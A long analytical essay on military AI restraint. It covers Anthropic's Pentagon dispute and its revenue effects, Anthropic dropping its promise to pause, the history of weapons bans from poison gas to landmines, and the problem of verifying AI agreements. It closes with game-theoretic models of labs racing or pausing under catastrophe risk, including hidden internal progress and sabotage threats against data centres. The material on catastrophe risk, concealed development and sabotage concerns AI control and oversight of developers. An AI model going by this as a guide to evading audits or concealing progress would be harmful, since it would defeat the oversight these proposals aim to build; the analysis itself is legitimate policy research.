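Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The clearest source for such a figure is Anthropic's forecast to Lin's court that it would lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue if all the bans stood. Lin blocked most of them within a month, so they never had their full effect. The table uses figures from her order and, for all government agencies, from Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

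Table 7. What Anthropic lost or feared losing

| Business | Why it was at risk | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | The Pentagon wanted different terms | Up to $200 million over two years |
| All government agencies | Trump's order to stop using Claude | Under 1 per cent of annual revenue |
| Defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | Hegseth's orders to contractors | 50 to 100 per cent of this revenue, in Anthropic's forecast |
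| Other companies | Fear of being associated with Anthropic | More than 100 worried customers; no measured loss |

Anthropic did lose some business. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Anthropic's sales grew very quickly over the same months. Particle News put the company's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about 14 billion dollars in February and 47 billion by the time the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Reuters, citing a source, reported that annualised revenue had passed 65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, a loss of 3 billion dollars a year would be less than 5 per cent of sales.

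This growth shows that Anthropic did not have to give in to survive, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. Demand was so high that Anthropic struggled to find enough computing power, and a company in that position can often replace one lost customer with another. A smaller supplier that depended on defence work might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or close.

The dispute did not deter investors either. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at 83 dollars each and raised 81.3 billion dollars, a record for an initial public offering, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed that day at 97.17 dollars. They were trading near 88 dollars the next morning when Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply-chain risk, but they had started falling before he spoke. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s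 S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could still lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, whatever the courts decide.

### Whether refusal changed what the military does

Google's departure did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon went on to use against Iran. Anthropic's refusal did not immediately stop the military from using Claude. The war began the day after Trump's order, and American forces used Anthropic's models in it, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or for the things that Anthropic refused to do.

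He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing battles and developing weapons. This complaint is broader than the one in the court record, where Anthropic held out over only two uses. He may have been describing those two uses loosely, or he may have meant the standard commercial terms, most of which Anthropic had already offered to drop.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented either of the two uses. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, Anthropic's limits would have changed little, and the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting them. If plans change, the military can turn to suppliers with looser terms. Anthropic's stand may have had a modest effect on the wording of contracts, since OpenAI would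 have had less reason to advertise limits on the same two uses if nobody had been arguing about them.

A company has more influence when buyers cannot easily replace its product. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Officials wanted the model badly enough to pursue it despite Anthropic's refusal of two other uses.

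### The promise to pause

Anthropic gave up a different limit in the same week that it defied Hegseth. In 2023 it had promised to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. The policy took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth, probably by coincidence, since companies do not rewrite such policies overnight.

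This is the best example here of competition undoing a voluntary limit, and it resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. A pause would have stopped Anthropic from improving the product that brought in nearly all its revenue, and every competitor would have gained immediately. The limits on military use directly affected less than 1 per cent of that revenue. A company can apparently keep a limit that affects a small part of its business while dropping one that affects all of it.

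Still, Anthropic had never announced a pause under the promise, so it acted on an expected loss rather than one it had suffered. It also stood to gain financially from dropping the promise. The promise concerned development, so it is only indirect evidence about deployment. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A company in an assurance game would behave similarly, refusing to hold back alone but willing to do so with others.

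### Market pressure and state power

According to the inevitability argument, a company that refuses military work will lose it, and perhaps other customers, to competitors that accept it. Anthropic lost its Pentagon agreement in roughly this way, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. If losing the agreement had been the only consequence, refusing would have cost Anthropic at most 100 million dollars a year.

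Government orders threatened most of the billions that Anthropic feared losing. OpenAI could offer the Pentagon better terms, but it could not forbid an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude in its accounts department. Hegseth tried to impose such a ban, until Lin stopped him. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off for every customer until officials lifted the restrictions. Mint does not link that episode to the dispute, but no competitor could have interrupted Anthropic's sales that way.

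A defender of the argument could reply that rivalry also explains the state's behaviour, but it explains at most part of it. Hegseth believes that the United States is in a race, and he may have thought that one supplier's limits would slow the whole military down. That could explain why he wanted "all lawful uses", but not why he went so far beyond changing suppliers when he had told Amodei that he had many others to choose from. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted a less hostile explanation for the designation before it, which was that the Pentagon wanted a clean break because working out which contractors could safely use Claude, and for what, would have taken time and money. Even on that account, the Pentagon needed a reliable model to compete with China, and it could buy one elsewhere.

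Coercion also makes it harder to judge the argument by what companies do. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. If Henderson is right about the choice facing the next supplier, more companies will accept the government's terms, and some will never mention their doubts. An outsider who saw AI companies working for the military might then conclude that the market had left them no alternative.

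## When states have held back from a useful weapon

A company that turns down military work usually loses it to a competitor, but governments could agree that no army should use a particular weapon, whoever makes it. The fourth premise of the inevitability argument is that no such agreement can hold all sides back. States have tried to limit weapons for more than two thousand years. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review these attempts in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* and call one successful if it changed what states built, deployed or used, even if a few states cheated. They note that states usually compete without any limits. But some limits have lasted for decades, and one largely survived a world war.

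### Poison gas

In 1899 European states agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, but the ban failed in the First World War. By early 1915 the armies on the Western Front had reached a stalemate, and German commanders hoped gas would break it. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, their troops opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines, where it injured or killed about 6,000 men. Germany claimed that it had kept the agreement because it had used canisters and not projectiles, although it had already fired gas shells at British and Russian troops to little effect. Britain retaliated with chlorine a few months later. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome, partly because soldiers soon had protective gear.

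The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let states keep them, and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. All the major powers had gas when the Second World War began, but they used very little of it on the battlefield, even while they were bombing one another's cities. Each side expected retaliation, and each knew by then that gas would add to the suffering without winning the war. Gas still had some military value, because it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows soldiers and spoils their aim. Britain planned to use it against captured ports if Germany invaded. Conscience does not explain the restraint, since Germany murdered people in gas chambers and Japan used gas in China, which had no gas of its own.

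The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans making and storing these weapons, and it has its own inspectors. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, the last that any member had declared. Some governments have still used gas. Syria did so before and after it joined the convention in 2013. In Ukraine, inspectors have found riot-control gas in samples from the front line, and the convention bans using it in war. The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent. Neither Syria's rebels nor Ukraine could respond with chemical weapons of their own.

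### Submarine attacks on merchant ships

Under the law of the sea before 1914, a warship could sink an enemy merchant ship only after giving a warning and making sure the crew was safe. A submarine that obeyed this rule had to surface and give up its only protection, hiding. The merchant ship could then ram it or open fire, and the submarine had no room for the merchant ship's crew.

German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. Then Britain blockaded Germany, and in February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. Germany paused the attacks several times in response to American protests, but in January 1917 it declared unrestricted submarine warfare, and the United States entered the war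 in April.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others objected that the problem was how navies used them. The naval powers therefore reaffirmed the old rules against sinking merchant ships without warning in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his navy to obey them on the day Britain declared war in 1939. But Britain again armed its merchant ships, which reported submarines' positions by radio, so within weeks Germany was allowing many attacks without warning. The United States did not try to follow the rules. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted warfare against Japan, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

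Nobody has repealed the 1936 rules. In 1946 the judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them, but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same. The submarine fits the inevitability argument very well, because it was extremely valuable and a captain who held back could lose his ship within minutes.

### Biological weapons

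Germ weapons could cheaply kill people or ruin crops over a large area, but they were slow, depended on the weather and could infect the attacker's own population. The United States renounced them in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, making and storing them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The programme continued into the 1990s, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the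 United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

A great power broke a treaty on a huge scale for about two decades and faced few consequences, which is strong evidence for the fourth premise. It is much weaker evidence for the third premise, that actors who hold back suffer severe losses. The United States kept its promise and did not suffer, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nearly 190 states now belong to the convention and no government admits to having biological weapons, though the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping programmes.

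### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, armies were nearly able to field lasers that would permanently blind enemy soldiers. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed for that purpose, and the ban took effect in 1998. More than 100 states have accepted it, including the United States, Russia and China. Many armies could build such a weapon, but none has fielded one.

The ban on blinding lasers is narrow. It allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, as well as lasers that measure distance or guide bombs. Armies that obey it can still dazzle or shoot enemy soldiers. The case shows that great powers can give up a weapon before they depend on it, but they gave up so little that the ban has never been tested much.

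### Anti-personnel mines

Anti-personnel mines are a cheap way to slow an attacker along a border that an army cannot fully guard. They also remain in the ground after a war and kill civilians. In 1980 states agreed on rules about where armies could lay them, but many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

Campaigners then pressed for a complete ban, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. By 2022 it had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Human Rights Watch found that Russian forces had used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine there. Scharre and Lamberth wrote that year that other countries might look at Ukraine and wonder whether membership was worth the military disadvantage.

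In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a member's withdrawal take effect while that member is at war. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay. About 160 states remain members.

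The withdrawals support the third premise, because these governments concluded that it had become too dangerous to keep a restriction their most likely enemy had never accepted. But Finland and Poland had kept to the ban since 2012 without being invaded, and both could leave six months after giving notice. Like Sweden with its railways, they changed their policy when the danger grew. Ukraine was already under attack and could not wait six months.

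### What makes restraint desirable and feasible

Scharre and Lamberth explain these results with two conditions. States must want the agreement (desirability), and it must work in practice (feasibility). Desirability depends on the weapon's military value compared with its "horribleness", a term that covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and threats to stability or the political order. Feasibility depends on whether:

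- the agreement draws a clear line
- armed forces can obey it in practice
- each side can see whether the others are obeying
- only a few states need to agree

They build on two earlier lists of conditions, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both put most weight on how effective a weapon is. In their own account, they give great weight to fear of retaliation and very little to whether an agreement is legally binding.

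Blinding lasers meet most of these conditions. They add little to what other weapons can do, and people find the injury horrifying. The rule is simple, an army can obey it by not building the weapon, and doctors would probably notice if soldiers began arriving with burned retinas. The limits on submarines met only some of the conditions. Sinking passengers and sailors without warning horrified people, few navies had to agree, and everyone could see when a ship went down. The rules still failed, because submarines were so valuable and a crew could die by obeying.

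A rule that a person must approve every shot from a ship's missile defences could fail for the same reason, because the crew may have only seconds to fire. But having a person check each building before an air strike would rarely put the attacker's own forces in such danger.

A clear line also helps explain why armies did not use gas on most battlefields in the Second World War, while air forces bombed cities. Britain and Germany at first tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians. On 24 August 1940 some German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon abandoned their restraint. Because some bombing was always permitted, neither government could be sure whether a stray bomb was an accident or a change of policy. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, pointed out that "no gas" is a simpler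 rule than "some gas". Any use of gas would have clearly broken it.

Restraint does not always require simple rules. The treaties on mines and cluster bombs sound absolute but allow many exceptions in their definitions. American and Soviet negotiators also made very complicated agreements work, but only two states had to follow them, and in peacetime. Formal inspection is rare. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major agreements outside the nuclear field have required verification since 1945: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, now abandoned. Elsewhere, states have mostly relied on what they could see for themselves.

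These conditions explain past cases better than they predict new ones. Scharre and Lamberth give no way to measure military value or horror, and there are so many factors that a historian can nearly always find one that fits. They acknowledge that favourable conditions do not guarantee success. A weapon's military value can also be hard to judge in advance, as it was with gas in 1915 and is now with much of military AI.

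### Limits on weapons that states kept

Nuclear weapons partly contradict the sceptics' view that states give up only weapons they do not need. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 states to have them within a few decades, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is part of the reason, but nuclear weapons are also very hard to build, and many states without them rely on an ally that has them.

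The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own nuclear forces. A 1972 treaty restricted missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles and lasted until 2019. The two governments managed to verify compliance even in difficult cases. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the INF Treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

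Many of these limits have now ended. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Scharre and Lamberth think the Cold War treaties succeeded partly because only two powers had to agree. The United States left the missile-defence treaty because of missiles in North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the INF Treaty did not bind China, and that treaty collapsed after years of Russian violations. These agreements show that rivals can limit a weapon they value highly, but also how easily such limits can end when new rivals appear.

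### Weapons abandoned without a treaty

Governments have also dropped many technologies without any agreement. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, described dozens of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His longer list had about 160 candidates, many of which he said needed further study. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Governments abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost and risks. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

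These cases count against the second premise as well as the fourth, because rivals do not always take an available advantage. How much they count depends on why the governments stopped. A state that drops a weapon because it works badly or would add little has not resisted competitive pressure. A ten-gigaton bomb, for example, would have added little to an arsenal that could already destroy any city. Maas found that governments stopped for many reasons, including cost, infighting between departments, public pressure and concern about the risks.

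Maas warns against assuming, in hindsight, that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Officials at the time were often unsure whether it would, and some stopped for other reasons. The warning is fair, but it is just as easy to credit restraint when a technology failed because of its practical limits. Maas says that electric cars lost ground in the United States after the 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Weak batteries also limited electric cars' range, which would explain much of the decline without any restraint.

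Maas does not conclude that restraint on AI is likely. Restraint was easier in past cases when a technology needed years of work before it produced anything profitable, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI mostly lacks these features. Several companies compete, and they sell each new model as soon as it is ready.

### Why a success rate would mislead

The measured success rate of arms control depends heavily on which cases are counted. In an invented example, a historian lists 20 agreements and finds that states kept 12 of them, or 60 per cent. If nine of the 12 successes concerned weapons of little value, and all eight failures concerned valuable ones, the rate for valuable weapons is only three out of 11, or 27 per cent. If the historian also missed ten cases in which governments quietly decided against a valuable weapon, adding them raises that rate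 to 13 out of 21, or 62 per cent. The real record is affected by both errors, mixing in weapons of little value and missing quiet decisions.

Failed weapons bans are easier to remember than successful ones. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but European armies adopted it anyway, and people still cite the case as proof that weapons bans are futile. Far fewer people have heard of the Strasbourg Agreement of 1675, in which France and the Holy Roman Empire successfully banned poisoned bullets for the rest of their war. There is even less record of weapons that nobody built.

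Governments also tend to negotiate limits where they expect to succeed, which inflates the success rate. The rate also depends on how long historians think a limit must last to count as a success. Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit the size of their fleets, and the limits held for about 14 years before Japan let them lapse. The limits failed if the aim was to prevent a war in the Pacific, but they saved money and delayed an arms race.

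Several agreements have clearly succeeded in holding rivals back, which refutes the claim that none ever can. Judging the odds that an agreement on AI would succeed is harder, because that requires knowing which of these weapons AI resembles.

### AI compared with earlier weapons

Fujimoto and Benz repeat three contrasts between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons need large, visible facilities. AI also changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finish it.

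*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI as worse placed on all of them.

Table 8. Dasdan's comparison of AI with earlier weapons

| Dimension | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
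| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Separable by level of enrichment | Inseparable |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Hidden in software |
| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to respond | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Interests behind it | Military | Military | Military and economic |

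Dasdan sees the decisive problem as the shared technology behind civilian and military AI. Both use the same models, chips and training methods, so he argues that stopping military AI would mean stopping economic AI too, which no country could accept. He also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite long-running international talks about weapons.

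A score of eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dimensions overlap. AI's high strategic value, its inseparable military and civilian uses, and the economic interests behind it all follow largely from its usefulness in business, so one fact counts three times. The table also makes restraint look easier in the earlier cases than it was. It describes chemical and biological facilities as visible, yet the Soviet agency Biopreparat hid a vast biological weapons programme for years. The taboo on gas was not always secure either. After the First World War, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service called gas as sportsmanlike as machine guns. The drone war is not evidence that an agreement failed under pressure, because Russia and Ukraine had never agreed to limit drones.

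### Limiting a use but not the technology

Scharre and Lamberth accept that a ban on all military AI is probably impossible. They compare such a ban to asking late 19th-century states to fight without any industrial technology. But those states did restrict particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, without restricting chemistry. Their limits on submarines and bombers failed because of how navies and air forces used these weapons in war, not because the same engines also powered civilian vehicles.

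States can ban the use of a technology as a weapon even when its military and civilian forms are identical, as they did with chlorine. Chemical companies made chlorine for civilian customers before Germany used it at Ypres, and factories still make it to treat water. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this production and bans chlorine only as a weapon.

However, such a ban is harder to enforce. After Syria had handed over its declared stockpile, its forces dropped chlorine on rebel towns. Biopreparat similarly hid its weapons work among medical research. A government with a large civilian industry can cheat more easily, and can resume a forbidden use faster if the agreement collapses. The inseparability that Dasdan stresses makes bans on particular uses less secure, but not impossible.

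The two sides are also partly discussing different things. Dasdan writes about AI that approaches or exceeds human intelligence and is mainly concerned with its development, whereas the reply is about deployment.

Most of Dasdan's dimensions would be much more favorable to an agreement among the nuclear powers that only people may order a nuclear launch. Only nine states would have to agree, automatic launch has no commercial use, and a government that adopted it would cause alarm rather than win prestige. Human officers are also a ready substitute, although a state that feared losing them in a surprise attack might disagree. Verification would still be difficult. Conditions are nearly the opposite for drone guidance. It has proved its value in battle, many countries and companies can build it, and following a target is hard to distinguish from choosing one.

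Software that proposes targets falls somewhere in between. States could keep using the software and agree on a minimum check for each building, which in most cases would be a small burden. But their enemies would find it very hard to tell whether they were doing the checks.

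## Whether agreements can restrain military AI

An inspector could find out whether an army really checks its targets by sitting in the room where officers approve strikes. Few armies would allow an enemy's inspector to do this, because the inspector would also learn which buildings the army meant to hit, what its satellites could see and how many analysts it had.

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is finding a workable level of monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. They found this difficulty in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arming between the world wars, and in the Cold War. In an online appendix, they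 extended their model to rivals who can both arm, and its main results still held.

Iran is an example of this trade-off. As Vaynman (2017) pointed out in *Is the U.S. about to 'cheat' on the Iran nuclear deal?*, visiting every Iranian military site would have been very useful for confirming that the country was doing no nuclear work there. The visits would also have revealed Iran's defences to countries that might attack it.

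### How much inspection is enough

Suppose that a state gains *G* by cheating if nobody notices, and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability *d*, cheating does not pay as long as

*dL* > (1 − *d*)*G*, or *d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a state gains 4 by cheating undetected and loses 6 if caught, inspectors need a better than 40 per cent chance of catching it to deter cheating. The state will accept inspections that thorough only if the agreement is worth more to it than keeping the secrets they would reveal. Weak inspections are enough when cheating gains a state very little, but if cheating could win a war, inspections must be nearly perfect and will probably be too intrusive for any state to accept.

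The loss *L* depends on what other states do when they discover a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act against violators because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it often keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. If a weak response makes *L* only 1 in the example above, inspectors need a better than 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat.

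The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Submarines fit this pattern, but the Soviet Union accepted limits on nuclear missiles it valued highly. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that we should ask why adversaries would negotiate an agreement at all before working out how to enforce one.

### Three things an agreement could limit

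Many critics of autonomous weapons want a rule that a person must approve every strike, but this would be very hard to check. An inspector looking at an air defence battery cannot see whether it needs an operator's approval to fire. The inspector could find out by examining the software, but that would also reveal how the battery tells a missile from a decoy, which an enemy could use to fool it. The inspection would be out of date after the next software update, because a programmer can remove an approval step in minutes.

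Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check independently against objective standards. AI has no equivalent. Some researchers are studying neural networks' internal structure to work out how they reach their answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

Inspectors could instead look at records after an attack. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's decision. An international body would hold only a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious strike, the army could open that one record and keep the others secret. This would give away little in advance, a great advantage over inspecting the software. But the record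 would not show how carefully the operator had decided, so the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described would pass inspection.

A limit on the number of autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. Satellites can count warships and missile silos, but thousands of attack drones fit in a warehouse. Suppose that a state has 100 depots and hides illegal drones in five of them. Inspectors who visit ten depots at random have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. The chance rises to 68 per cent with 20 visits and 93 per cent with 40, but that many visits could also give the inspectors' own military information it could use to bomb the depots. Inspectors would also have to distinguish drones that pick their own targets from drones that follow a target chosen by a pilot, and the two may differ only in their software. Limits on numbers look more practical for large uncrewed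 ships and aircraft, which are expensive, few and visible.

Large data centres are the easiest of the three to observe because of their size and enormous electricity use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause in which the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train new models only in audited facilities. Counting chips reveals less than inspecting what they compute, though an audit could still expose intelligence work that runs on the same machines.

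However, limits on data centres mainly restrict the training of new, more capable models. They would do little about the targeting software that armies already have, and nothing about a guidance program that runs on a small chip inside a drone. The easiest limit to verify would therefore slow AI development but only indirectly affect how armies use AI.

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of inspections. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI. This works only against targets that states can find and damage, such as data centres.

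### Why developers might stop together

Much of the recent theory on mutual restraint is about AI developers. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why restraint is hard. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

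When the risk is low, a firm does best to keep developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. This changes when the proportional gain in profit from a little more development no longer exceeds the added risk. In one of the paper's examples, the risk starts at a rate of 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of development. Development alone raises profit at a rate of 0.3, and rivalry can add 0.5 when the firms are level. The firms would stop after about one unit without the rivalry, but with it they may continue to about 3.5 units, where the risk is four times its starting rate.

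If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, either can safely stop first, because its rival will then have no reason to continue and will stop too. If the rival finds out late, it carries on in the meantime, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, both firms may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay ensures that they eventually stop, though each would still prefer the other to stop first.

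In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival is a reckless type that will never stop. With low trust, both firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because at moderate trust it can encourage a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, which can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have worked.

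### Hidden progress

Most pauses are temporary. A second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and the firms' maximum speed of 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and it then strikes at a rate that we can treat as a constant, *h*. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β.

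- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms race, and a lasting agreement to keep pace with safety research is not stable.
- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is stable and constant racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research moving at half the firms' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90 per cent of their top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gives up much less by slowing down to match it. The range between the two limits resembles the assurance game.

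Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a firm's progress and the moment its rival can see it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead that its rival may never close. At low risk, firms will not keep pace however short the delay is. At intermediate risk, they can keep pace only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk they can do so however long it is. Firms that fear disaster more can tolerate a longer delay. With the payoffs above, a discount rate of 3 and safety at half speed, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 time units when *h* is 0.6, and about 0.6 when it is 0.9.

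Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could shorten this delay. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept such evaluators. The model suggests this would help, provided the evaluators tell rivals enough about what they find.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

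Gan, an economist, used a model of three competing labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, and a lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan took several numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including the race's length of 18 months and its 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

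A racing lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative risk measure by at least 8.3 percentage points. If the labs had to follow one rule that maximised their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the risk it adds for the industry.

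Table 9. Three labs in Gan's model

| What the labs do | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of a common rule | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, and race | 75% | 54% |
| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, development takes 69 months. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no such rule. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs spend more on safety, but the labs would then race faster, which would undo some of that benefit.

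The 75 per cent risk and the 18 months are assumptions, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The calculation can therefore show what a common rule would change if the scenario were right, but not how dangerous the real race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these estimates are for AI in general rather than for an unrestrained race.

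The accord also has little relevance to war, because its four layers concern how companies control their models, not what an army does with a model after buying it.

### Agreements that weaken with time

Gan also modelled a pause between two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), in which one country is six months ahead. The follower at first gets about 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both agree to pause but keep adding computing power. A country that breaks the agreement can therefore advance faster in the second year than it could have in the first, and its rival has less time to respond.

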